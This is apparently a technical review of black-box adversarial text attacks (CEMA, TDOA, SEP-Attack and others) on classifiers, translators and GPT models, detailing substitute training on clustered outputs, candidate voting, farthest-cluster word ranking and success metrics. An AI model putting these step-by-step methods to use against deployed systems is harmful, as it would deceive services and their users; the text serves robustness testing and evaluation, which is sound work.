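Wang, Xiao and colleagues argue for two clusters because they expect three or four to merge into two eventually. When they raised the number from two to four, two average success rates fell, from 58.83% to 46.20% and from 64.55% to 52.10%. The corresponding BLEU scores rose from 0.16 to 0.41 and from 0.18 to 0.32, so the attack damaged the translations much less. Both starting success rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's main two-cluster results, which average 67.7%. The drop of about 12 points is probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

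The choice of clustering method made little difference. Average ASR was 67.7% with spectral clustering, 65.2% with K-means and 65.1% with BIRCH, and BLEU stayed at about 0.21.

The choice of embedding mattered even less. Average ASR was around 67.7% whether the embeddings came from mT5, XLM-R (another multilingual model) or one-hot encoding, which represents items as strings of zeros and ones and uses no pre-trained model. This doesn't quite fit the hypothesis, because one-hot encoding doesn't capture that "excellent" is closer in meaning to "terrific" than to "awful". The clusters may therefore not need to reflect any deep meaning.

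Another possible explanation is that the clusters follow the victim's labels, since two identical labels still get identical one-hot vectors while two different reviews do not. The ablations do not include a substitute trained on randomly assigned cluster labels, which would help to separate these explanations. If that substitute did nearly as well, most of CEMA's success would have to come from how it edits and selects texts.

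### From 10 queries to 2,000

More auxiliary texts produced better attacks. These are the results on SST5 for the three models in one of CEMA's main victim systems, which combines two DistilBERT classifiers (DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT) with an English–Chinese translator.

| Auxiliary texts | ASR, sentiment | ASR, emotion | BLEU, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.38% | 32.06% | 0.19 |
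| 50 | 63.71% | 45.64% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 73.57% | 62.27% | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 83.04% | 76.76% | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 87.56% | 83.27% | 0.10 |

Most of the gain on the sentiment classifier comes from the first 100 texts. Later texts add more on the emotion classifier, perhaps because two clusters built from a few texts match the six emotions only roughly. A larger set helped less in some cases. On the Emotion dataset, increasing the set from 100 to 2,000 texts raised the attack success rate against a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, only from 60.4% to 67.45%.

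The translation results follow a different pattern. With ten auxiliary texts, BLEU is already down to 0.19, and adding another 1,990 lowers it by only 0.09. A substitute trained on ten examples can't have learned much about the translator, so the edits themselves probably cause most of the drop, however the attacker chooses them.

VDBA gives another reason to ask how much the victim's outputs contribute. It never queries the victim and clusters the texts without any outputs, yet its reported success rates on text classification are above 40%. CEMA, with ten queries, averages about 43% across the eight classifier results. The two attacks differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison, but a tester could measure the outputs' contribution by running CEMA twice on the same system, once with the outputs in E and once without them.

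### Where the auxiliary texts come from

In CEMA's main experiments, the auxiliary texts come from the texts that the attacker later tries to alter. The attacker needs only the victim's outputs for these texts, not their correct labels. An earlier paper, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (2021), similarly trains a substitute on the victim's outputs for part of its test set, but its attacker also gets probabilities.

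The overlap between the auxiliary texts and the test set can't explain much of CEMA's success. A hundred texts are 4.5% of SST5 and 5% of Emotion, so even if CEMA succeeded on all of them only because it had already queried them, its success rates would rise by no more than about five percentage points. CEMA gains more from the auxiliary texts matching the rest of the test set in subject, length and style. With 2,000 auxiliary texts, the overlap would be about nine-tenths of SST5 and all of Emotion. If those texts also come from the test set, the attacker makes about one query per text and loses much of the benefit of CEMA's low query count.

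This arrangement is more realistic for some attackers than for others. A company that posts thousands of fake reviews already has plenty of texts to send, but a customer with one complaint would have to collect other people's reviews.

To test the second situation, Wang, Xiao and colleagues took 100 auxiliary texts from the other dataset, using Twitter messages to attack film reviews and vice versa. On SST5, the attack's success rate fell from 73.6% to 64.0% against the DistilBERT sentiment classifier, but only from 62.3% to 60.8% against the emotion classifier paired with it. The average across all four classifier results on SST5 fell from 68.9% to 59.0%. Success rates fell further on Emotion, from 66.6% to 49.4% on average and from 65.4% to 36.0% against the DistilBERT emotion classifier.

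The attacks on translators were also weaker with the unmatched texts. For film reviews, the BLEU score rose from 0.15 to 0.27 for Ali Translate and from 0.29 to 0.36 for Baidu Translate.

So an attacker can use texts from elsewhere, though this lowered average ASR by roughly 10 to 17 points in these tests. But both datasets consist of short English texts that express feelings, and an attacker who had only contracts or news reports might do worse. Before CEMA, *Explain2Attack* (2020) had already used a substitute trained on a neighbouring domain to rank the words in a text by importance without querying the victim.

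A robustness test should use auxiliary texts that match the system's usual inputs, to measure what a well-supplied attacker could do, and also texts from another source, to measure what happens when the attacker has to guess what those inputs are.

### TDOA and outputs without a fixed list of labels

TDOA applies the same kind of clustering to a single task whose output has no fixed form. A multi-label classifier may return "joy" for one text and "joy", "surprise" and "love" for the next. A language model may give answers that are not on the list in its prompt. Wang, Liang and colleagues argue that an attacker can target the broad category, here positive emotion, because it stays the same when the exact labels vary.

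Their attacker sends 50 auxiliary texts to the victim. For each one, an embedding model turns the text into one vector and all the returned labels, taken together, into another. The attacker joins the two:

E = [e(x), e(y1, ..., yl)]

Here l is the number of labels, which can differ from text to text. CEMA gives each output its own vector, so the length of E depends on the number of tasks. TDOA encodes the labels as a group, so E has the same length however many labels the victim returns. Labels with similar meanings, such as "happy" and "joy", should also produce similar vectors, so the attacker does not need a complete list of possible labels.

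K-means then divides the texts into three clusters, and the attacker trains a substitute to predict the cluster from the text. TDOA uses the same squared-error formula as CEMA. With three clusters, the formula makes sense only if each cluster label is a vector such as (1, 0, 0). If the labels were the numbers 0, 1 and 2, it would penalize confusing 0 with 2 four times as heavily as confusing 0 with 1, although the numbering is arbitrary.

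Wang, Liang and colleagues also describe how moving a text to a different cluster can leave some of its original labels in place. A victim might label a text with disappointment, annoyance, remorse and surprise, and the clustering might place it among the negative texts. The attacker could move it out of that cluster without removing the surprise label, because surprise need not be negative. To measure such partial success, they use the label intersection attack success rate (LI-ASR), the average share of the original labels that disappear.

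Another experiment replaced the cluster-trained substitute with a more conventional one: a model trained on the victim's own dataset for the multi-label classifiers, and Claude for the GPT models. Average LI-ASR fell by 26.15% and average ASR by 22.95%. This is better evidence for cluster labels than the bird-and-cat analogy, because it compares them with an alternative. The comparison on the multi-label classifiers is more convincing than the one on the GPT models, where Claude may have been a poor choice of substitute. TDOA ranks words by the substitute's probabilities, which a chat model such as Claude does not readily supply.

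As in CEMA, no embedding was consistently better than the others, and one-hot encoding again performed about as well as the rest. The clustering method mattered somewhat more. On Emotion, LI-ASR ranged from 41.36% to 53.65% across three clustering methods, though ASR stayed between 50.30% and 51.90%.

TDOA's success rates rose with the number of clusters, the opposite of the effect in CEMA. With two, three and four clusters, its average ASR was 38.03%, 43.47% and 50.40%, and its LI-ASR was 35.84%, 40.71% and 46.56%.

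Wang, Liang and colleagues attribute the rise to TDOA choosing edits that push the text towards the cluster farthest from it in meaning, while CEMA accepts a move to any other cluster. For example, reviews could be arranged on a line from −2 (scathing) to 2 (glowing), with a mildly favourable review at 0.6. With two clusters, centred on −1 and 1, the boundary is at 0, so an attacker can change the review's cluster only by making it look unfavourable.

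If there are four clusters, centred on −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the boundaries are at −1, 0 and 1. The nearest boundary is now at 1, above the review. An attacker using CEMA could cross it by making a favourable review look more favourable, which would not push a classifier that had labelled it positive towards a negative label. An attacker using TDOA would instead move the review towards the cluster at −1.5, which is 2.1 away, compared with 1.6 for the farther of the two original clusters.

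Having fewer examples of each cluster might contribute to CEMA's decline, but is unlikely to fully explain it. With four clusters, CEMA has an average of 25 texts in each, while TDOA has only 12 or 13 and still improves.

The target label may not fully explain the results either. TDOA stops as soon as the substitute predicts any new cluster, so a text may never reach the distant one. The average similarity of its adversarial texts to the originals also fell from 0.976 to 0.947 as the number of clusters grew, and larger edits tend to fool more models whichever cluster they target. The two attacks also faced different victim models and tasks. A cleaner test would run CEMA on one system with two, three and four clusters, with and without the farthest-cluster target, and hold the similarity of the finished texts constant.

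## Generating candidate texts and choosing which one to send

CEMA then runs several ordinary classification attacks on the substitute. In the main experiments, Wang, Xiao and colleagues use TextBugger and two attacks that need the substitute's gradients, HotFlip and FD. Each attack produces its own altered version of the same review, and the attacker must pick one to send without knowing which will fool the shop's models.

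### Three candidates and a vote

The attacker first removes any candidate whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8. The paper's formula for this stage also requires the candidate to change the victim's output. The attacker can't check that without querying the victim, so the condition is better read as the goal of the attack than as a second filter.

The attacker then trains further substitutes, each on a random 80% of the auxiliary texts and their cluster labels, and counts how many of them each candidate fools. If x is the original, x̃j is the j-th candidate and s1 to sw are the retrained substitutes, then:

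Ikj = 1 if sk(x̃j) ≠ sk(x), and 0 otherwise

score of candidate j = (I1j + ... + Iwj) + pj

Here pj is the change in predicted probability that the edit causes. It lies between 0 and 1, so in practice it only breaks ties between candidates that fool the same number of substitutes. The attacker sends the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose a customer writes, "The toaster is excellent and heats evenly." Three methods each produce a candidate, and the attacker has five retrained substitutes. The figures are invented.

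| Candidate | Similarity | Substitutes fooled | Change in probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misspells "excellent" | 0.95 | 3 | 0.41 | 3.41 |
| B: replaces "evenly" | 0.91 | 3 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
| C: replaces four words | 0.74 | 5 | 0.80 | removed |

Candidate C fools every substitute, but its similarity is too low. A and B each fool three substitutes, and A ranks higher because it changes the probability more. However, the shop's translator might correct the misspelling in A and mistranslate the new word in B. The attacker would still send A, because the score doesn't include results for individual tasks.

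The retrained substitutes are also much alike. Two random samples of 80 texts from the same 100 share 64 texts on average and at least 60, and every sample uses the same cluster labels. The vote can therefore catch an edit that works only because of a quirk in one training sample, but not clusters that have little to do with the shop's tasks, because all the substitutes would share that fault.

Attackers had combined methods before CEMA, but they relied on the victim's answers to do it. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, a genetic algorithm takes over on texts where a modified BERT-ATTACK has failed, so the attacker has to know the victim's answer before deciding whether to continue. A wider search also needs more queries to the victim. When the attack considered 72 replacements per word instead of 36, with a looser limit on which ones it accepted, its success rate against a BERT rumour detector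 rose from 43% to 50%, but the average queries per text rose from 763 to 1,224. CEMA runs the search on the substitute instead, where extra attempts take only computing time.

### Does adding methods always help?

Wang, Xiao and colleagues give two reasons for using several methods: a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that fools the victim, and more likely to include one that passes the similarity filter. They present both as a theorem. If Au means that at least one of u candidates fools the victim, and Bu that at least one is similar enough, the theorem states:

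P(Au) ≤ P(Au+1) and P(Bu) ≤ P(Bu+1)

This is true because adding a candidate does not remove the earlier ones, so a set that already contained a working text still contains it. One of the paper's appendices gives roughly this argument in words.

The formal proof uses a different argument, which is wrong. If the methods succeed independently, with probabilities p1 to pu, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p1) × ... × (1 − pu). The proof's error is the claim that the chance is at most this product when the methods are dependent. If two methods work on the same half of the texts, both fail on the other 50%, but the product is only 25%.

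Even a correct upper limit would not prove the theorem. Limits of 25% for two methods and 12.5% for three are compatible with actual failure rates of 5% and 10%, in which case adding the third method would have raised the failure rate.

The paper's own test of independence contradicts the inequality. Wang, Xiao and colleagues ran five methods on a subset of their test data and recorded how often each succeeded and how often each pair succeeded on the same text. HotFlip and TextBugger each succeeded on 72.5% of texts, FD on 40.5%, DeepWordBug (which edits characters) on 52.5%, and PSO (the particle swarm search) on 76.5%. The table shows five of the ten pairs, and its last column is calculated from the reported rates.

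| Pair | Both work, if independent | Both work, observed | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD and TextBugger | 29.4% | 31.0% | 82.0% |
| FD and HotFlip | 29.4% | 31.5% | 81.5% |
| TextBugger and HotFlip | 52.6% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| TextBugger and PSO | 55.5% | 54.0% | 95.0% |
| DeepWordBug and PSO | 40.2% | 35.0% | 94.0% |

The first three rows show the pairs of attacks that CEMA's main experiments combine. In each pair, both attacks succeed on the same text more often than they would if they were independent. TextBugger and HotFlip both fail on 12.5% of texts, compared with the 7.6% expected if their failures were independent.

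Wang, Xiao and colleagues treat the methods as independent because the average difference between the predicted and observed figures is only 0.17 percentage points. That average is small because positive and negative differences cancel. The differences for individual pairs range from −4.94 to +5.16 points and average 2.4 points when their signs are ignored. All the reported rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of about 200 texts. With a sample that size, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than three points, so the largest ones are probably real.

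If CEMA's three methods were independent, at least one of them would work on about 95.5% of texts:

1 − (0.275 × 0.595 × 0.275) = 0.955

Even without this assumption, the observed overlaps show that at least one method works on between 87.5% and 96.5% of texts. The three success rates add up to 185.5%, and the overlaps between pairs add up to 120%, so the share of texts on which at least one method works is 65.5% plus the share on which all three do. That last share is at most 31%, the smallest overlap between two methods. It is at least 22%, because FD's overlaps with the other two methods add up to 62.5%, which is 22 points more than the 40.5% of texts on which FD works.

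TextBugger and HotFlip together reach 87.5% without FD, so FD might add nine points or nothing. TextBugger and PSO alone reach 95%. A tester who wants a strong set of candidates should look for methods that fail on different texts, since another method that succeeds on the same texts adds little.

A better set of candidates can still lead the attacker to choose a worse text. Suppose the attacker in the toaster example had run only the second and third methods. Candidate C would have been removed and B sent, and B might have fooled every model in the shop. Adding the first method brings in A, which outscores B, so the attacker sends A instead. If A fails against the shop, the attack fails, even though the larger set contains a working text, as the theorem guarantees.

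The theorem also treats fooling the victim and passing the filter as separate events, and different candidates may do each. For example, only C might fool the shop, while only A and B are similar enough to send.

### How much of CEMA's success comes from the candidates

The best evidence that using several methods helps in practice is an ablation by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, who reduced the number of candidates from three to one by using only TextBugger. On film reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 73.6% to 50.4% against the DistilBERT sentiment classifier and from 62.3% to 29.2% against the emotion classifier paired with it. Average ASR over all eight classifier results fell from 67.7% to 37.3%. Average BLEU rose from about 0.18 to 0.34, so the attack also damaged the translations much less.

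These drops are large enough that CEMA's lead over other attacks seems to depend on having several candidates to choose from. In the paper's main comparison, where each competing attack could make up to 55 queries per text, PSO averages a 41.5% success rate on the same eight results and HQA-Attack averages 37.8%. With one candidate, CEMA is roughly level with HQA-Attack and behind PSO. The cluster-trained substitute does reduce the number of queries, since it lets the attacker reach that level with 100 in total.

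The ablation doesn't separate the value of the extra candidates from the value of the vote, because an attacker with one candidate has nothing to vote on. A third condition that chose randomly among three candidates would have shown how much the vote contributes. In the independence test, a random choice among the three methods would succeed on 61.8% of texts, compared with 72.5% for TextBugger alone, because FD is much weaker. If the methods compare similarly in the ablation, this suggests that voting works better than choosing at random.

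The 95.5% estimate is not an upper limit for CEMA's main results. TextBugger scores 72.5% in the independence test but only 24.7% to 50.4% across its eight results in the ablation, so the two experiments must differ in the victim, the texts or the definition of success.

In an ablation on Twitter messages, success against the DistilBERT sentiment classifier rises from 29.2% with TextBugger alone to 80.8% with all three methods, which is a surprisingly large gain. It would require HotFlip or FD to succeed where TextBugger failed on at least 51.6% of all the messages. That is hard to reconcile with an independence test in which both methods tend to succeed on the same texts as TextBugger. A tester reproducing CEMA should record each method's success separately to find the source of such a gain.

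Extra methods can also help an attacker meet a higher similarity threshold. Wang, Xiao and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 and the number of methods from three to six. Across four classifier results, ASR fell by 2.6 to 6.4 points, while BLEU rose by only 0.01 or 0.02. Average similarity rose only from 0.93 to about 0.95, so most of the texts sent under the lower threshold were probably already well above 0.8. Because the experiment changed both settings at once, it doesn't show how much the three added methods helped.

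### Aiming at the farthest label

TDOA focuses more on directing a single search, which aims for the cluster farthest in meaning from the victim text. Wang, Liang and colleagues represent each cluster by the average embedding of its auxiliary texts and measure its distance from the victim text as one minus the cosine similarity.

The attacker ranks words by deleting each word w in turn, as in other attacks on classifiers, but records how much the farthest cluster's probability rises:

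priority of w = P(far | text without w) − P(far | text)

The attack then replaces words in order of priority, each time choosing the synonym that raises this probability most. The search stops when the substitute model predicts any new cluster or when similarity to the original falls to 0.94.

This can produce a different order from an ordinary attack. For example, the substitute might give "The kettle is superb and came early" probabilities of 0.80 for praise, 0.15 for neutral and 0.05 for complaint, where complaint is the farthest cluster. Deleting "early" might change these to 0.50, 0.41 and 0.09, and deleting "superb" might change them to 0.62, 0.18 and 0.20. An ordinary attack would start with "early", because deleting it lowers the probability of praise by 0.30, compared with 0.18 for "superb". TDOA would start with "superb", because deleting it raises the probability of complaint by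 0.15, compared with 0.04 for "early".

In the ablation, farthest-label targeting raised average LI-ASR from 33.81% to 40.71% and average ASR from 37.05% to 45.53%, while similarity fell from 0.978 to 0.969. The paper's sentence on these figures reverses the direction of some changes, but the higher success rates match its main results for the full method. The ASR gain may be overstated, because 45.53% matches the main result for Twitter messages alone, and the average over both datasets is about 43.5%. If the 37.05% covers both datasets, the gain is about 6.5 points rather than 8.5.

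This targeting would not help CEMA as it stands, because CEMA uses two clusters. Their probabilities add up to one, so the words that most raise the other cluster's probability also most lower the current one's. The targeting makes a difference only with three or more clusters, and CEMA performed worse with that many.

### Building candidates on several models at once

In CEMA, the attacker generates candidates using one substitute and uses the others only to judge them. *SEP-Attack* uses several substitutes with different architectures during the search itself. To attack a BERT classifier, for example, it uses ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network, all trained for the same classification task as the victim. An edit that lowers the confidence of all four is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one design. CEMA's substitutes are nearly identical, so an edit that works on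 all of them may still depend on such a peculiarity.

The search is guided by a weighted sum over the four models:

δ = w1·m1 + w2·m2 + w3·m3 + w4·m4

Here mn is the n-th model's probability for the correct label minus its highest probability for any wrong label. A large δ means the models confidently give the right answer, so the attacker tries to lower it.

The attacker cannot know in advance which of the four models most resembles the victim, so it runs the search with four different sets of weights. It chooses them using a determinantal point process, which favours sets that differ from one another. This process treats each set as a vector and scores a group of vectors by a determinant that grows as their directions become more different. With two models, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) score 0.64, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) score 0.01.

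For each set of weights, the attacker replaces important words with synonyms until the text is a distance of 0.2 from the original, past the final limit of 0.15. They then restore original words one at a time, each time choosing the word whose return leaves δ lowest, until the text is back within the limit. Overshooting the limit lets the attacker undo replacements that turned out to be unimportant. Ten rounds with each of the four sets of weights produce 40 candidates.

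To choose among the candidates, the attacker replaces a few of the changed words in each one with close synonyms and averages δ over the resulting texts. A good candidate should keep its effect after these small changes, because one that works only in one exact wording is less likely to fool a different model. The number of texts averaged is 2% of the number of words, rounded up, so a review of 50 words or fewer is scored on only one text.

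The ablations suggest that this selection step adds little. Against BERT, removing it lowered the success rate from 58.8% to 58.4% on news articles and probably from 93.0% to 92.7% on Yelp reviews. One table lists 99.1% for the full attack on Yelp, but 93.0% appears in three places, and the main table reports 99.1% for a different dataset. Using random weights lowered success slightly more, to 57.3% on news articles and 89.7% on Yelp.

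Selection matters less here than in CEMA because the attacker sends up to ten of the 40 candidates and needs only one to work. Most of the benefit probably comes from the search. The older Ensemble attack also used a group of substitutes and had the same ten-query limit, but it fooled BERT on only 27.5% of the Yelp reviews.

### What each approach costs

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an attack that generates only one text per input and doesn't query the victim while making it. The attacker keeps the first half of the original and uses GPT-2, an older language model, to write the rest, guided by gradients from a substitute model with only about 1,000 trainable parameters. The attack succeeded on 54.6% of texts in one sensitive-information dataset but on 0.7% in a spam dataset. Rewriting half of a message also makes it harder to preserve the meaning.

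The following totals are for attacking 1,000 texts and include sending the finished texts.

| Attack | Substitutes | Finished texts sent per original | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEMA | six | 1 | 1,100 |
| TDOA, one attempt | one | 1 | 1,050 |
| TDOA, five attempts | one | 5 | 5,050 |
| SEP-Attack | four | up to 10 | up to 10,000 |
| Q-FAKER | one | 1 | 1,000 |

Attacks that send several versions of a text succeed on that text if any version fools the system, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those of attacks that send only one.

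CEMA's six substitutes take about 24 minutes to train and occupy 2.5 GB. Once they are trained, scoring a review and its three candidates takes only 24 predictions, even when all six substitutes vote. Wang, Xiao and colleagues nonetheless list the extra time and storage as the method's limitation. TDOA needs only one substitute, and its targeting requires no additional training.

*SEP-Attack* does most of its computation in the search. It took 20.6 seconds on news articles and 245.4 seconds on Yelp reviews, apparently per text. At that rate, a thousand Yelp reviews would take about 68 hours. Raising the allowed overshoot from 0.2 to 0.225 increased the success rate on Yelp only from 93.0% to 94.2%, while the time rose to 289 seconds.

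SEP-Attack also needs four good classifiers for the victim's task and the correct label of every text. For the shop, an attacker could assemble four classifiers for sentiment and four for emotion, but a French translation has no correct label whose probability the search could lower. An attacker might avoid this problem by training four different architectures to predict CEMA's clusters and running SEP-Attack's search on those models. The candidates would then have to fool models that differ in design as well as in training sample, but the clusters would still be only weakly related to translation errors.

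## Measuring success when there are several outputs

Suppose an attacker sends the shop 100 altered reviews, and the software gets 70 sentiment labels, 60 emotion labels and 50 French translations wrong. The number of reviews with all three outputs wrong could be anywhere from 0 to 50.

### Attack success rates and the joint rate

For n attacked texts, let Fi(t) be 1 if task i fails on the adversarial version of text t, and 0 otherwise. The ASR of task i is the average of Fi(t) over all the texts. The joint success rate is the average of the product:

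joint = (1/n) × [sum over all t of F1(t) × F2(t) × ... × FN(t)]

The product is 1 only if every task fails on the same adversarial text. If a1 to aN are the separate success rates, they limit the joint rate without fixing it:

a1 + ... + aN − (N − 1) ≤ joint ≤ the smallest of a1 to aN

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero.

On SST5, CEMA fooled the DistilBERT sentiment classifier on 73.57% of texts and the emotion classifier paired with it on 62.27%. Based on these rates alone, the share of texts that fooled both could be anywhere from 35.84% to 62.27%. It is lowest if the emotion classifier failed on all of the 26.43% of texts that the sentiment classifier withstood, and highest if every text that fooled the emotion classifier also fooled the sentiment classifier.

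| How the failures overlap | Both fail | Only sentiment fails | Only emotion fails | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 35.84% | 37.73% | 26.43% | 0% |
| Independently | 45.81% | 27.76% | 16.46% | 9.97% |
| As much as possible | 62.27% | 11.30% | 0% | 26.43% |

The true joint rate is probably above 45.81%, because some texts are likely easier to attack than others whatever the task. But readers can't check this, because the tables from Wang, Xiao and colleagues give only a separate figure for each task. Anyone who saved the outputs could calculate the joint rate without sending another query.

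The range of possible joint success rates gets wider as the number of tasks grows. In a test with six tasks, CEMA's success rates on SST5 against the four classifiers were 75.91%, 74.90%, 67.04% and 62.82%. Even without counting the two translators, the attack could have fooled all four classifiers on anywhere from zero to 62.82% of the texts. If its successes against each classifier were independent, that rate would be 23.9%.

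The number of texts also affects how precise the joint rate is. A measured joint rate of 46% has a margin of error of about two percentage points with 2,210 texts, but about ten points with 100 texts, which is a more likely size for a test of a paid service.

### What counts as a failure

Published definitions of ASR use different denominators. Wang, Bao and colleagues divide the number of wrong predictions by the number of adversarial texts. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, measure the share of inputs for which the attack finds a successful text. If an attacker tries 100 reviews, produces adversarial versions of 60 and fools the classifier with 45 of those, the rate is 75% by the first definition and 45% by the second.

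Papers also differ in how they treat texts that the model got wrong before the attack. Morris and colleagues start only from inputs that the model classifies correctly. CEMA's appendix instead takes the victim's answer to the original text as the true label, so an edit that corrects a wrong label would count as a successful attack. For a combined system, the cleanest denominator is the number of texts that the system got right on every task before the attack. If the shop's models are all right on the same 60 of 100 reviews, the joint success rate should be a share of those 60.

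A changed label may also matter little. SST5 has five classes, from very negative to very positive, and a change from "very positive" to "positive" counts as much towards ASR as a change to "very negative". The shop might count only changes that would send a review to the wrong team.

A language model's output can change without the attack causing a new mistake. For example, the model may answer "Joy" for the original text and "Happy" for the altered version. It may also give different answers when it receives the same text twice. A tester should send some unaltered texts twice and report how often the output changes, because the attack has a measurable effect only if it changes outputs more often than that.

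### BLEU and a correct synonym

BLEU measures the shares of a translation's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference translation. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the translation is shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "Le service était excellent et la livraison rapide", which has eight words. The attacker changes "excellent" to "remarkable" in the English input, and the translator correctly outputs "remarquable".

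| Length of sequence | Number in the translation | Number also in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 7 |
| 2 words | 7 | 5 |
| 3 words | 6 | 3 |
| 4 words | 5 | 1 |

BLEU = (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.0625^(1/4) = 0.50

One good synonym has halved the score. "Épouvantable" (dreadful) would also score 0.50 in the same position. If the translator instead wrote "lente" (slow) for the last word, "rapide", BLEU would be 0.84, because a word at the end belongs to fewer sequences. So a translation that says the delivery was slow scores much better than one that is entirely correct.

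With two synonyms, "remarquable" and "prompte" for "rapide", no four-word sequence matches and BLEU is zero, unless the software adds a small correction for missing matches. Calculating BLEU over a whole test set reduces this effect, because the software adds up matches from all sentences before taking the mean. But a joint success rate requires judging each text separately, and BLEU is least reliable for single short sentences.

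If the original translation matched the reference exactly, BLEU fell by more than half for the version with two synonyms, so Sadrizadeh and colleagues would count it as a successful attack even though the translator made no mistake. CEMA's average BLEU of 0.14 on its English–Chinese translator has the same weakness. If that figure is an average of sentence scores, at least 72% of the sentences must score below 0.50, but some of those translations may still be correct.

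### chrF and relative decrease

chrF compares short sequences of characters instead of words, so it gives credit for a word that is nearly right. If the reference has "rapide" and the translation has "rapides", BLEU counts a wrong word, but five of the six letter pairs in "rapides" also occur in "rapide". *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) compared automatic scores with human judgements of meaning, and *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations* reports that chrF agreed with people significantly better than BLEU did.

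The choice of metric can change how two attacks compare. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked an English–Chinese translator, TransFool reduced BLEU by 71% of its original value and WSLS reduced it by 72%, so the two attacks look about equally damaging. But TransFool reduced chrF by 27% and WSLS reduced it by 52%, almost twice as much.

These percentages are relative decreases, which Sadrizadeh and colleagues call RDBLEU and RDchrF. If B0 is the score before the attack and B1 the score after it:

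RDBLEU = (B0 − B1) / B0

A fall in score from 0.40 to 0.10 is a relative drop of 0.75, and a fall from 0.80 to 0.50 is a relative drop of 0.375, although both scores fell by 0.30. The relative drop makes it easier to compare translators with different starting scores.

CEMA's results give BLEU after the attack but not before it. A final score of 0.14 is a relative decrease of 0.86 if the translator started at 1.00, but only 0.53 if it started at 0.30. TDOA's results use this relative decrease (RDBLEU), so comparing the two attacks on translation requires CEMA's starting scores.

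In Wang, Liang and colleagues' TDOA results for three commercial translators, RDBLEU and RDchrF never differ by more than 0.03 for any attack, including TransFool. This is puzzling because changing a few words normally lowers BLEU much more than chrF. In the white-box tests by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, TransFool's RDBLEU was more than twice its RDchrF for every translator. Different data might explain part of the discrepancy, but a tester should recalculate both metrics from saved translations before treating their agreement as confirmation.

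### When there is no reference translation

Neither SST5 nor Emotion comes with French or Chinese translations. CEMA's appendix uses a reference translation to define a successful attack on a translator, but Wang, Xiao and colleagues don't state where the references for these datasets came from. They could have come from a few different sources, and the source affects what the success measure captures.

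The simplest reference translation for BLEU is the translator's own output for the original text. The score then starts at 1.00 and measures how much the French output has changed. It can't show whether the French has become worse, and a translator that was wrong before the attack and right afterwards would get a lower score.

Comparing the output with a human translation of the original text detects errors better, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues use such references. But this comparison still penalises a translator for correctly translating the edit. When their attack changed "Oregon" to "Quebec", a perfect French translation would have said "Québec" and lost points against a reference that said "Oregon". Their printed examples use different colours for changes that follow directly from the edit and changes that are the translator's fault, but the BLEU score does not separate them.

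*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations* suggests allowing for the edit by measuring both sides. If s is the similarity between the original and altered source texts, and d the relative decrease in translation quality, the attack succeeds when:

s + d > 1, which is the same as d > 1 − s

An attack succeeds when the translation loses a larger share of its meaning than the source text did. Suppose an edit keeps 0.85 of the source's meaning and the translation score falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The relative fall, d, is 0.25, which exceeds the source's loss of 0.15, so the attack succeeds. If the edit had kept only 0.70 of the source's meaning, the same fall would not count. This test works only if the similarity scores measure meaning well, and a BLEU-based d would still rise when the translation merely used synonyms.

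The most direct approach is to judge the translation against the altered text that the translator received. This can be done by a bilingual reader or a learned quality metric, which is a model trained to estimate how people would rate a translation. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) rejected BLEU because they had no reference translations for their generated texts. They instead used human ratings and two learned metrics that don't need references, xCOMET and MetricX.

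They wanted to make harder test sets for translators, so they allowed their method to change the meaning. For example, it turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report into one about an odd old man insulting someone at a market. Their results are still useful for comparing metrics with people's judgments. ATO-Direct and ATO-TwoPhase are two versions of their method.

| Source text | xCOMET, from 0 to 1 | Human rating of the translation, from 1 to 5 |
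|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 3.9 |
| Words replaced by a language model | 0.86 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 0.86 | 3.5 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 0.82 | 3.4 |

xCOMET fell by 0.05 for paraphrases, although the human rating did not fall at all. It also gave the same score to the language model's texts and to ATO-Direct's, while people rated the translations of the latter lower. Part of the disagreement may come from the samples. The xCOMET figures average 200 texts and three translators, while the 13 raters judged translations of 25 texts by one translator. With so few texts, the confidence intervals for 3.8 and 3.4 overlap.

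A tester can use a learned metric to find suspicious translations and then have bilingual readers check them. The readers need to see the source text. In one example from Kalikman and colleagues, the translator dropped a whole sentence, and the remaining Spanish gave no sign that anything was missing. The test should also include harmless paraphrases, to show how far the metric falls without an attack.

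### Texts with several labels

For classifiers that return several labels, TDOA's results use LI-ASR, the average share of the original labels that disappear. If Oi is the set of labels for the i-th original text, Ai the set for its adversarial version, and the bars mean the number of labels in a set:

LI-ASR = 1 − (1/n) × [|O1 ∩ A1| / |O1| + ... + |On ∩ An| / |On|]

Suppose the classifier labels a review with joy, surprise and love, and the altered version with joy and anger. One of the three original labels remains, so the text contributes 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

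The formula ignores labels that the attack adds. If an attack changes a review's labels from "joy" to "joy" and "anger", the change adds nothing to the score, although the "anger" label might be what sends the review to the complaints team. The Jaccard coefficient, which Wang, Bao and colleagues list as a measure of similarity between texts, would count the addition. It divides the number of shared items by the number of different items in either set. Here the coefficient is 1/2, so the attack would score 0.5 if success were measured as one minus the coefficient.

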